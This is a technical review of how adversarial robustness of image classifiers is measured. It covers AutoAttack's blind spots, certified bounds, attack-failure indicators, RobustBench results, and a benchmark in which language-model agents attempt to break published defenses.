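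They also built ensembles of three such models. An ensemble picks one of its models at random each time it classifies an image or supplies a gradient. The table gives accuracy for ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images at ε = 8/255. The last column shows accuracy under PGD with gradients that skip the front end.

| Classifier | Clean | PGD | Square Attack | PGD that skips the front end |
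|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91% | 0% | 1% | – |
| One network with front end | 91% | 88% | 1% | 0% |
| Random ensemble | 92% | 2% | 76% | – |
| Random ensemble with front ends | 91% | 89% | 74% | 3% |

The front end defeats PGD but not Square Attack, and the random choice of network does the reverse. A classifier with both defenses seems robust to either attack. AutoAttack's versions of PGD did somewhat better than ordinary PGD, but the full ensemble still had 70% accuracy against them and Square Attack combined.

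The most extreme result came from classifiers that were first adversarially trained with a small limit of 2/255. An ensemble of three, each with a front end, had 94.4% clean accuracy. Auto-PGD reduced this to 92.4%, and adding Square Attack reduced it to 90.8%. The best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, had 71.1% accuracy under attack at the time. RobustBench does not accept randomized models, but a researcher who ran AutoAttack privately could have believed this ensemble was about 20 points better than anything else.

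The simple adaptive attack ran Auto-PGD on the classifiers without their front ends. The full ensemble's accuracy on the resulting images fell to 18.2%, because the front ends hardly altered them. AutoAttack already contained a strong enough search method but had been using the wrong gradient.

The front end is made entirely of standard, differentiable parts, including a shortcut that adds the original image back to its output. Boytsov and colleagues found no numerical errors in it and did not identify exactly what spoils the gradient. The chain rule at least shows how this can happen. If f is the front end and h is the classifier, the gradient of the loss is

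∇ₓ L( h(f(x)) ) = J(x)ᵀ · ∇_u L( h(u) ), evaluated at u = f(x)

where the matrix J(x) describes how the front end's output responds to tiny changes in its input. Even if f(x) is almost equal to x, J(x) can be far from the identity matrix.

For example, the function f(x) = x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never moves a colour value by more than about a quarter of a step. But its slope varies between −9 and 11 and is negative about 47% of the time, and whenever it is negative, an attacker who followed the gradient through the function would go the wrong way. Averaging over the ensemble's random choices would not fix this, because every network in the ensemble has misleading gradients.

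Square Attack reduced accuracy from 92.4% to 41.0% on a single adversarially trained classifier with a front end, but an ensemble that answers each query with a randomly chosen network interferes with its search. A square added to the image may appear to help only because a more easily fooled network answered that query. The search can also stop as soon as one network misclassifies the image, even if the other two would classify it correctly. These problems probably explain why Square Attack left accuracy at 76% even on an ensemble of three ordinary, undefended networks. Croce and Hein had averaged over 20 passes when they used the attack on randomized defenses, but Boytsov and colleagues do not describe doing the same.

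Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built other ensembles that chose randomly among three different kinds of adversarially trained network, without front ends. PGD without averaging left these ensembles with 64% to 67% accuracy, but AutoAttack left them with 29% to 47%. That was slightly below the three networks' average accuracy when PGD attacked each one separately. AutoAttack could work despite the random choice as long as each network had usable gradients.

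Several checks would have exposed the problem. Square Attack did far better than the gradient attacks on a single model, and the models with front ends still classified some images correctly at ε = 1, where an attacker can replace the whole image. AutoAttack also warns users when a model seems random, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to overlook and had missed its significance themselves. The version it recommends for random models leaves out Square Attack, so they had to add it.

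### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification is another defense that relies on randomness. It adds random noise to an image, uses an image-generating model to remove the noise, and classifies the result. Removing the noise is meant to remove any adversarial change too. The output varies from run to run, so an altered image may fool the classifier only some of the time.

AutoAttack's code runs the classifier once on an altered image to decide whether the image is adversarial. Suppose one attack finds an image that fools the classifier in 20% of runs, and a later attack could find one that fools it in 80%. If the first image fools the classifier in that one run, the code keeps it and never tries the later attack.

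*AutoAttackFix*, a 2025 paper by Liu, Liu and colleagues, describes a corrected attack that runs the classifier 20 times on each candidate input and keeps the candidate that causes the most errors. On diffusion-based purification, this raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 percentage points, so some published robustness figures for these defenses may be too high by a similar amount. The usual increase is presumably smaller.

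Croce and Hein had used a similar rule to choose among the attacks' results over five runs in their 2020 tests of randomized defenses. Researchers who relied on the default code did not have that safeguard.

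## Can a fixed attack confirm that a defense is robust?

AutoAttack is known to have missed adversarial examples only where someone later found them. For most defenses, nobody has searched harder, so high robust accuracy under AutoAttack could mean either that the defense is robust or that the search failed.

### A limit in one direction only

An adversarial example proves that an image is vulnerable, and anyone can check it by running the classifier. When AutoAttack finds no such example, it has ruled out only the versions of the image it tried, which are a tiny fraction of those allowed. It uses gradients to skip most of the others, but this works only if the gradients are reliable, which is in doubt for a new defense.

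Take a deterministic classifier and n test images. Let V be the set of images that it gets wrong under at least one allowed change, counting no change at all as one of them. Let Bₐ be the set of images that attack a breaks, including those the classifier already got wrong. Every image in Bₐ comes with an actual wrong answer, so it also belongs to V. The same is true of the union of the four sets that AutoAttack's components break. Therefore

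1 − |V|/n ≤ 1 − |B₁ ∪ B₂ ∪ B₃ ∪ B₄|/n ≤ 1 − |Bₐ|/n

True robust accuracy is at most AutoAttack's figure, which is at most the figure for any one of its four attacks. Adding a fifth attack could lower AutoAttack's figure but not raise it. These figures give no lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an image that survives every attack may still have an adversarial perturbation that the attacks missed.

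Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and wrote that it was not "the ultimate adversarial attack".

A randomized model's true robust accuracy is the average, over the test images, of the lowest probability of a correct answer that any allowed change can produce. Average accuracy on an attack's images is still an upper limit on this value, apart from sampling error, if the tester scores the images in fresh runs. But if the tester counts an image as broken after a single error in many tries, the measured accuracy can fall below the true value. A classifier that randomly errs 10% of the time on every input has 90% accuracy, but it would classify only 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of images correctly in all 20 of 20 tries. Croce and Hein instead averaged over five runs, and their nine results for randomized defenses had standard deviations between 0.03 and 0.85 points.

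The limit is also certain only for the images tested. Croce and Hein used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, and AutoAttack left one model with 27.6% accuracy on them, so the model's robust accuracy on those photographs can be no higher. For similar photographs in general, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a tester could be about 95% confident only that robust accuracy is below 30%.

### What a certificate adds

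Confirming robustness requires a lower limit, which means proving for individual images that no allowed change alters the answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, trained networks for which such proofs are cheap to compute. Their method builds on interval bound propagation, which starts with the range each pixel may take and works out the range of every value in the network, layer by layer. If a layer computes Wh + b and its inputs h lie between l and u, its outputs lie within

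W · (u + l)/2 + b ± |W| · (u − l)/2

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At the end, the calculation gives a lower limit on the correct class's lead over each other class. If all these limits are positive, the image has a certificate.

The ranges are often too wide because the calculation treats values in the same layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two units both compute x + 1, where x ranges from −1 to 1, and the correct class's lead is 1 plus the first unit minus the second. The lead is always 1, but each unit ranges from 0 to 2, so the calculated lower limit is 1 + 0 − 2 = −1. An image without a certificate may therefore be either robust or vulnerable.

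Croce and Hein tested one of these networks on MNIST with a perturbation limit of 0.3. They cite a verified lower bound of 93.32% on its robust accuracy, and their AutoAttack result gives an upper bound of 93.96%. (They probably didn't test the best network in the main results of Zhang and colleagues, which has a certified accuracy of 92.98% and a different clean accuracy.) The two bounds divide the 10,000 test images as follows.

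| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| The classifier is wrong before any attack | 162 |
| AutoAttack finds an adversarial example | 442 |
| Neither an adversarial example nor a certificate | 64 |
| A certificate rules out every allowed change | 9,332 |

True robust accuracy is thus between 93.32% and 93.96%. AutoAttack alone could not have supplied the lower number, however many images survived.

The certificate also makes it possible to estimate what share of the vulnerable images the attack found, which nobody can calculate without one. At most 506 correctly classified images were vulnerable, and AutoAttack broke 442 of them, or at least 87%. Square Attack alone broke 441, targeted Auto-PGD 350, and FAB only 154.

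### Why certificates fall short on harder images

Deciding exactly how far a network's output can move is NP-complete, so in practice the worst cases become unmanageable as networks grow. Faster methods compute looser ranges for the output, and these are very loose on ordinarily trained networks. Zhang and colleagues address this by training the network to reduce an upper limit on its worst-case loss, which leads it to learn weights that make the ranges tight.

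A network trained with one method's bounds can be hard to certify with another method. For a small MNIST network trained with interval bounds, the interval method failed to certify 10.68% of images, while CROWN, which usually gives tighter bounds, failed to certify 65.26%.

On CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255, the drawback is lower accuracy. The table compares two of Zhang and colleagues' networks with the adversarially trained model by Mądry and colleagues. The attack was PGD with 200 steps for the first two and AutoAttack for the third.

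| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, highest certified accuracy | 45.98% | 34.58% | 33.06% |
| Zhang and colleagues, more weight on clean accuracy | 54.53% | 34.26% | 30.45% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | – |

The upper and lower limits on the first network's robust accuracy are only 1.5 points apart, so its robustness is known almost exactly. But it misclassifies more than half of the unmodified images, and its clean accuracy is barely higher than the Mądry model's accuracy under attack. Someone choosing between the two has to decide whether a proven robust accuracy of 33% is preferable to a probable 44%.

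The trade-off remains in recent work. In *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, Jung and Szyller (2026) trained the same type of network with standard adversarial training and with Zhang and colleagues' method. The first gave 84.22% clean accuracy and 49.43% robust accuracy under a 20-step attack, while the second gave 35.94% and 25.82%. Better certified results exist. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), Lipschitz-based methods, which restrict how fast a network's output can change, clearly lead at this limit.

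Jung and Szyller also tested randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. It classified 74.41% of clean images correctly, but its certificates are probabilistic and use the l2 norm, with an average certified radius of 0.455. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by c produces an l2 change of about 55c, so that radius guarantees safety against l-infinity changes of only about two colour steps, compared with the usual eight.

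Given unlimited time, complete verification could determine whether a network is robust on every image. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes it as a major computational bottleneck for certified networks, and the competition's benchmark deliberately includes cases on which a leading verifier ran out of time. Researchers in this area use attacks to put an upper limit on the accuracy that could be certified. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports AutoAttack accuracy next to certified accuracy, and *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) treats accuracy under attack as the most that complete verification could certify.

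A certificate also makes a claim that is easier to refute. As Jung and Szyller point out, one counterexample is enough to disprove it, whereas no single adversarial example can disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy, which already allows for failures. (Certificates are not entirely beyond doubt either, since they can fail through rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.)

Jung and Szyller looked for weak spots by giving 1% of the training images a wrong label. After adversarial training, they searched for small changes to these images that would make the network predict the original label. They succeeded on 91.10% of the images that the network had learned to mislabel, compared with 36.82% for targeted attacks on ordinary images. Robust accuracy on the test set was 51.31%, which did not reveal this weakness. With the two certified methods, they never succeeded inside a certified radius,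 and the mislabelled images had much smaller radii (0.061 on average under smoothing, against 0.449 for ordinary images). False labels make it unnaturally easy to change the prediction back, so the success rate doesn't apply to real photographs. But average accuracy can hide very weak spots, and certificates at least show where they are.

### How much is survival worth?

A defense that has survived a strong attack is still more likely to be robust than one that nobody has attacked. Bayes' rule gives the size of the difference. Call a defense robust if its true robust accuracy is no more than three points below its designers' claim, and say that it passes if AutoAttack's figure is no more than three points below. A robust defense always passes, because AutoAttack's figure cannot be lower than the true one. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the defense is robust, and let f be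 the false-pass rate, the probability that a fragile defense passes. Then

P(robust after a pass) = p / ( p + (1 − p) · f )

The numbers below are invented.

| Probability before the test | False-pass rate | Probability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.36 |

Passing a fixed attack is good evidence that a defense is robust if fragile defenses rarely pass, but it is no evidence if they always pass. The last row shows that a defense that seemed unlikely to be robust remains doubtful even after passing a good test. Passing a second attack adds little unless that attack can break fragile defenses that the first one misses.

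Nobody has measured f for AutoAttack. Measuring it would require a representative set of fragile defenses. f is probably low for ordinary adversarial training, where more flexible searches have found robust accuracy only slightly lower than AutoAttack did, and higher for detectors and randomized models.

The false-pass rate also depends on whether the designers knew the test. Almost all the defenses in the 2020 evaluation came before AutoAttack, so nobody could have adjusted them to it. A designer today can run AutoAttack throughout development. If they try four fragile variants, each with an independent 0.2 chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 0.59. Publishing a variant that passes therefore raises the false-pass rate from 0.2 to about 0.6, and the probability that a defense is robust after it passes drops from 0.83 to 0.63.

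This can happen to an honest designer. The robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack equals the true robust accuracy plus the share of images that are vulnerable but that the attack missed. A designer who chooses the variant with the highest measured accuracy therefore favours missed images as well as robustness. The harm comes from repeated attempts and from a gradual shift towards designs that the test handles badly. Leaving failed defenses unpublished would not cause it, because the calculation already considers only defenses that pass.

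Gradient masking can produce high scores against a fixed attack. Boytsov and colleagues estimate that their gradient-masking ensembles came close to the best AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Testing with an attack that the designers have not seen gives better evidence, because they cannot have chosen the defense for its results against that attack.

### An inference from 2025

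In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) used a form of adversarial training that leaves unaltered the parts of an image that matter most for classifying it. They tested the resulting networks with AutoAttack and argued that their robustness figures were "unlikely to be inflated by obfuscated gradients or other easily circumvented defenses", because AutoAttack combines varied attacks, one of which needs no gradients.

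The conclusion is reasonable, mainly because the defense changes only the training images and produces an ordinary deterministic classifier, the type AutoAttack suits best. In 2020, AutoAttack also exposed weaknesses in five modified forms of adversarial training that long PGD runs had missed.

The argument from Square Attack is much weaker. The Mądry model's accuracy was about nine points higher under Square Attack alone than under the full set of attacks. If an equally robust network had useless gradients, AutoAttack could therefore overstate its robustness by about that much. The error could be far larger for a network like the one by Chan and colleagues, whose accuracy barely fell under Square Attack alone.

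Redgrave and Czajka also repeated every experiment five times, which averages out differences between training runs but doesn't reduce an error that the attack makes on all of them. They could have learned more by looking for signs that the attacks had failed.

### Automatic warnings

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added checks to AutoAttack's code that warn the user when the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient, for example when the classifier behaves randomly or its gradients are zero. The checks add little overhead, but they help only if the user acts on the warnings, which Boytsov and colleagues at first failed to do.

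RobustBench added a related flag, which marks an evaluation as possibly flawed if Square Attack alone leaves lower accuracy than the gradient-based attacks. Applying this rule to the 2020 results for individual attacks would flag nine of the 49 deterministic models. One is the k-winners-take-all network, where AutoAttack's figure was much too high. The other eight are MNIST models, including the certified one, whose AutoAttack figure is at most 0.64 points above its true robust accuracy. The flag shows that the gradient-based attacks fell short, but AutoAttack's overall figure may still be accurate because it includes Square Attack.

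### Indicators of attack failure

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022), went further and monitored the search itself. They defined six indicators.

| Indicator | Condition |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs by an average of at least 10% at 100 random points very close to the image |
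| Silent success | The search passes through an adversarial example but ends on an image that isn't one |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten iterations still bring at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss |
| Transfer failure | The altered image fools a stand-in model but not the defense |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change |

Silent success, in which an attack finds an image that fools the classifier but returns one that doesn't, was a new finding. It could happen with the versions of PGD in four widely used software libraries because they returned the last image of the search even if an earlier one had fooled the classifier.

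Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to flawed evaluations of seven defenses, using 100 images for each. At least one indicator gave a warning in every flawed evaluation, but none did in two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network. The researchers then repaired each flawed attack according to the warnings. The table also shows the results of the two forms of Auto-PGD without repairs.

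| Defense | Original attack | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | Repaired attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
| Random image transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble by Pang and colleagues, 2019 | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Detector by Yu and colleagues | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
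| Detector by Sotgiu and colleagues | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

For the ensemble, the indicator for incomplete optimisation flagged every image, and running the attack for more steps was enough to fix it. Other repairs needed more judgement. JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so the attack needed an approximate gradient and a goal that pushed the classifier towards a confident wrong answer. Pintor and colleagues did not find a way to automate these kinds of choices.

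Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent robust models with Auto-PGD. All six showed unconstrained failure, and they called the evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for at least one of the models, the one by Carmon and colleagues. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack failed on three or four of ten images, depending on the loss, but the automated search by Yao and colleagues lowered the model's AutoAttack figure by only 0.02 points. An attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search effectively within 8/255 of it.

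A lack of warnings from the indicators does not guarantee that a defense is robust either, because a stronger attack might still succeed. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of error but cannot show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, tested attacks on a problem with a known answer. For each test image, their procedure works as follows:

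1. Draw random altered versions of the image, some well inside the allowed limit and some exactly on its edge.
2. Run them through the defended network up to its last layer.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it perfectly separates the inner versions from those on the edge.
4. Run the original attack on this new classifier, starting from the unaltered image.

The versions on the edge are now adversarial examples by construction, so an adequate attack should find one. The test score is the share of images for which the attack succeeds, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. A random search with about the same number of tries shows whether the task was too easy. The procedure also matches the new classifier's logits to the original range, because the size of the logits alone can make an attack fail.

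The test flagged the original evaluations of 11 out of 13 defenses, including two defenses that nobody had yet broken. The first, by Sarkar and colleagues, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%, but the original attack scored only 0.04 on the test. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the evaluation code had let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After they fixed this and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, the test score rose to 1 and the defense's accuracy fell to 1% or less. The second, by Yang and colleagues, included a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector lowered the defense's accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

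The test wrongly passed two evaluations. In one, the attack tried to move each image away from the classifier's predicted label instead of the correct label, which sometimes corrected images the classifier had already gotten wrong. The planted problem could not reveal this error because the new classifier always starts with the right answer. In the other, an evaluation of the feature-scattering defense, even random search solved the planted problem more than 75% of the time, so passing was little evidence that the attack was strong.

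Parts of AutoAttack also failed the test. Zimmermann and colleagues used attacks from AutoAttack to re-evaluate Zhang and Xu's adversarial-interpolation model and Mustafa and colleagues' network with separated features. The attacks greatly reduced both models' accuracy but scored below 0.95 on the test. On Mustafa's network, Auto-PGD left 8.16% accuracy, while FAB, which did well on the planted problem, left 0.71%. One attack's failure doesn't mean that the full set would fail, but it is a reason to suspect that the 36.45% accuracy of Zhang and Xu's model under AutoAttack is too high.

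Zimmermann and colleagues compare an evaluation to the proof of a theorem. A mistake in the proof doesn't make the theorem false, but it removes the reason to believe it. In the same way, an attack that fails the test provides no support for a defense, even if the defense is robust. An attack must pass before its results can support a defense, but passing isn't sufficient, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones. The tester can make the task harder by moving the new classifier's boundary closer to the planted examples, but if the task becomes too hard, even an adequate attack will fail.

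## Did later papers report robustness more accurately?

AutoAttack's code has been public since March 2020, so designers of defenses can run it before they publish. Croce and Hein kept adding new defenses to tables in the code's README file. If a paper reported its own robustness figure, they listed it next to AutoAttack's. They stopped updating the CIFAR tables in September 2021.

The README lists 19 CIFAR-10 models under an l-infinity limit that were not in the 2020 study, and 17 of them have a reported figure. For 12 of those 17, the reported figure is within 0.1 points of AutoAttack's. The median drop is zero, compared with 3.92 points in the study. Here are five of the 12 matches and all five exceptions.

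| Defense | First public | Clean | Reported | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal and colleagues, largest network | Oct 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 65.88% | −0.01 |
| Wu and colleagues, extra data | Apr 2020 | 88.25% | 60.04% | 60.04% | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues, no extra data | Apr 2020 | 85.36% | 56.17% | 56.17% | 0 |
| Pang and colleagues, training settings | Oct 2020 | 86.43% | 54.39% | 54.39% | 0 |
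| Cui and colleagues | Nov 2020 | 88.70% | 53.57% | 53.57% | 0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, milder training attacks | Feb 2020 | 84.52% | 54.36% | 53.51% | 0.85 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mar 2020 | 86.04% | 54.64% | 51.56% | 3.08 |
| Huang and colleagues | Feb 2020 | 83.48% | 58.03% | 53.34% | 4.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | Sep 2019 | 87.50% | 65.04% | 56.29% | 8.75 |
| Jin and Rinard | Mar 2020 | 90.84% | 71.22% | 1.35% | 69.87 |

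The dates explain most of the pattern. All five exceptions were public by the end of March 2020, so their designers had little or no chance to use AutoAttack. The median drop for these five was 4.69 points, close to the study's. Eleven of the twelve matching models come from papers first posted in April 2020 or later, and the entry for the twelfth links to a request on the project's GitHub page.

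### What a matching figure means

Gowal and colleagues ran AutoAttack themselves, along with another attack called MultiTargeted. There is strong but indirect evidence that Wu and colleagues ran it too. Their reported figures match AutoAttack's to two decimals on four models, across two datasets and two norms. On 10,000 images, each match means that exactly the same number were classified correctly under attack, and a different attack would hardly ever produce the same number all four times.

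The agreement between the two figures shows that designers had adopted the standard test and that Croce and Hein could reproduce the result. It provides almost no further evidence about robustness, because both figures come from the same attack and any error in that attack would affect both.

The figures from Gowal and colleagues are a little more informative because they used an extra attack. On their four CIFAR-10 models, the extra attack broke between one and six more images out of 10,000 than AutoAttack alone. But on CIFAR-100, their reported figures were 0.6 and 0.8 percentage points higher than AutoAttack's.

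### The two largest exceptions

Jin and Rinard reported 71.22% robust accuracy, which would have been the highest in the table by more than five points. AutoAttack reduced it to 1.35%, a larger drop than any in the 2020 study. The README lists this result for the first version of their paper and one saved network, so it may not apply to later versions.

Wang and colleagues changed adversarial training to give more weight to images that the network already misclassifies. They reported 65.04%, compared with 62.5% for Carmon and colleagues, but under AutoAttack their network scored about three points lower than Carmon's. It was still among the ten most robust in the table, so the method had a real effect even though the reported figure was much too high.

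High clean accuracy was a warning sign in the 2020 study, and it would have correctly flagged Jin and Rinard's defense too. But it would also have wrongly flagged the largest network by Gowal and colleagues, which has slightly higher clean accuracy than Jin and Rinard's and whose robustness figure held up.

These tables cannot show how accurate the literature as a whole became. Designers who ran AutoAttack and got a poor result had little reason to submit their models, and those who never ran it may not have submitted theirs either. ClusTR, a defense first posted in June 2020, has an accuracy of 0.00% under AutoAttack, so publishing the test did not stop people from proposing defenses that fail it.

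### RobustBench

In October 2020 Croce, Hein and six other researchers launched the RobustBench ranking, with AutoAttack as its standard test. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues explain in *RobustBench* (2021) that they chose AutoAttack because it needs no tuning, includes both attacks that use gradients and attacks that don't, and had lowered almost all the published robustness figures. They promised to replace it if another fixed attack consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. In April 2026 the ranking still used AutoAttack.

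The organisers run the test themselves, on a network that the designers must supply. They also fix the limit on the attacker, for example at 8/255 for l-infinity changes on CIFAR-10. This makes the results comparable, unlike those of the 2020 study, which used mixed limits. They accept some entries without a network if the designers have run AutoAttack, but mark these as unverified.

Three kinds of classifier are not eligible:

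- classifiers whose gradients with respect to the image are generally zero, for instance because they round the input to a few levels
- randomized classifiers
- classifiers that run an optimisation of their own on each image before answering

Croce and colleagues argue that such features usually obstruct attacks without making a model more robust, and that no standard test works reliably across them. They chose reliable figures over including every defense, and they admit that this choice could bias the ranking. For example, the ranking excludes ME-Net and JEM, whose reported figures were among the most overstated in the 2020 re-evaluation.

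A shared library also lets anyone load most of the ranked networks with two lines of code, which removes much of the work that had made re-testing slow. It gives people who design attacks many more targets, too. They had often tested new attacks on the same two defenses, and the gap between the best and second-best attacks on the Mądry model had shrunk to 0.03 points.

Croce and colleagues also invite others to submit results from adaptive attacks, which they describe on the RobustBench project page as complementary to AutoAttack. If any attack reduces a model's accuracy below the AutoAttack figure, the ranking lists the lower figure in a separate column as the best known robust accuracy.

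### How far do stronger attacks lower the figures?

In April 2026, the RobustBench ranking for CIFAR-10 under l-infinity perturbations listed 98 defended models. The best known robust accuracy equalled AutoAttack's figure for 82 of them and was lower for 16. For 11 of those 16, the difference came from the designers' own tests with AutoAttack and MultiTargeted and was at most 0.13 percentage points. A twelfth model had a gap of 0.37 points, and the other four had gaps of 2.2, 3.1, 7.1 and 11.1 points.

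Equal figures often mean only that nobody has submitted a better attack. For example, the column omits the slightly lower result that Yao and colleagues' automated search found for the model by Carmon and colleagues.

The 11.1-point gap is for the k-winners-take-all network, whose accuracy fell from 18.50% to 7.40% under 30 restarts of Square Attack. In the other three cases, designers had added a component to an already robust network. One added a neural ODE block, which computes its output by solving a differential equation. The other two added MeanSparse, an operator that suppresses small deviations of a network's internal features from their average. RobustBench's CIFAR-100 ranking has a fourth such case, which also uses MeanSparse.

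| Added component | Without it, best known | With it, AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, smaller network, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, larger network, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

Each component seemed to add between one and five points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but under the stronger attacks all four networks had lower robust accuracy than the networks they were built from. For the neural ODE block, adversarial examples made on the original network were enough to show this. For MeanSparse, the attackers used Auto-PGD with an approximate gradient for the added operator.

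The originals may not have been tested against equally strong attacks, so the components did not necessarily reduce robustness. But the apparent gains are gone, and designers use gains like these to claim new records. Errors of two or three points matter more now that neighbouring entries near the top of the ranking often differ by less than a point.

RobustBench turns on its reliability flag only if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points. The flag is on for the k-winners-take-all network and the neural ODE, but not for any of the three MeanSparse networks.

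The leading CIFAR-10 model in April 2026 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It was a very large network trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. The best model in the 2020 study had 59.53% robust accuracy, about 14 points lower. Most of this rise is probably real, because stronger attacks have changed the figures for ordinary adversarially trained networks very little. The best model still fails on more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

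### Is the setting realistic?

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021), in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, argued that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, because a simple detector can spot them. Their detector applies a Fourier transform to an image, which measures how much of it consists of coarse and fine patterns, and passes the result to a standard classifier. They then counted only the attacks that both fooled the network and escaped detection:

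undetected success = success rate × share of altered images that the detector misses

AutoAttack fooled their CIFAR-10 network on every image, but the best version of the detector that looked only at the images caught all of them. Two older attacks, DeepFool and one by Carlini and Wagner, look for the smallest change that fools the network. They also succeeded on every image, but the same detector missed 53% of the DeepFool images and 43% of the Carlini and Wagner images, which is not much better than guessing.

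Lorenz and colleagues also objected that CIFAR-10 images are too small to be representative. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 pixels a side, the detector missed 11% of AutoAttack's images, and at 64 pixels it missed 4%. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack remained hard to detect at both sizes.

The network in these experiments had no adversarial training, which weakens the first objection. A tiny change is enough to fool such a network, but Auto-PGD can still use the full 8/255. FAB looks for the smallest change, but on an undefended network Auto-PGD leaves it almost no images to attack. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller limits and still found AutoAttack easier to detect than the other attacks. However, they trained the detector on each attack's images, and none of the attacks was designed to evade it. Adaptive attacks had defeated many detectors that looked just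 as good in this kind of test.

The experiments therefore show that AutoAttack's images are easy to detect, which matters to someone choosing an attack against a monitored system. They don't show that a high score overstates a defense's robustness, because robust accuracy counts every allowed change, detectable or not.

The broader complaint, that this threat model is a poor guide to practical security, is harder to dismiss. Croce and colleagues do not seem to have replied to it directly, but they had already conceded much of it. They call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and they warn that a good score does not guarantee safety in real use. They defend the size limits by arguing that such small changes should not alter an image's true label.

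### Can language models do the adaptation?

RobustBench relies on volunteers for adaptive attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could carry out such attacks. Their benchmark has 75 implementations of defenses, of which 51 are real research code from 46 papers and 24 are simplified versions from a self-study course.

To find real defenses, the researchers started with 612,495 papers and narrowed them down to 211 varied defenses with public code. They got the code from only 46 of those papers to run. The rest failed mostly because the code needed outdated software or lacked instructions. The researchers don't suggest that the other papers were wrong, but an outsider could not easily check the reported figures for most of the selected defenses.

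An agent is a language model that can run programs and revise its work. It receives the defense's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within a fixed limit. These can then be scored automatically, without judging the agent's reasoning. An attack succeeds if it reduces the defense's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

That criterion is hard to meet when a defense works. An attack would have to push the Mądry model's accuracy below 43.57%, and even AutoAttack doesn't quite do that. Some of the defenses that agents fail to break may therefore be robust.

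The first results appeared in March 2025. In the version of *AutoAdvExBench* published that July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) added a newer model and combined the results of several agents.

| Agent | Simplified defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

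Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 did almost equally well on the simplified defenses, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many real ones, a difference that testing only on simplified defenses would not have shown.

In the March experiments, most failures came before the models had properly begun searching for adversarial examples. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 11 of the 51 real defenses. Of the other 40, it could not turn 20 into a working function from image to class scores, and it could not get usable gradients for another nine. No model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow. The attempts cost between about $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, depending on the model.

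AutoAttack leaves these steps to the tester, who must supply a working classifier and deal with any component that blocks gradients. An agent can do some of that work, and unlike the automated search by Yao and colleagues, it isn't limited to a fixed list of parts. It could therefore test detectors and unusual designs that RobustBench excludes. Carlini and colleagues chose defenses for variety and kept only a few forms of adversarial training, so their success rates do not indicate how agents would do against RobustBench's top models.

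An agent is less suitable for ranking defenses, because its results depend on the model, the software around it and how long it runs. But the adversarial examples it finds are as easy to check as any others, and RobustBench could list the resulting accuracies as best known figures.

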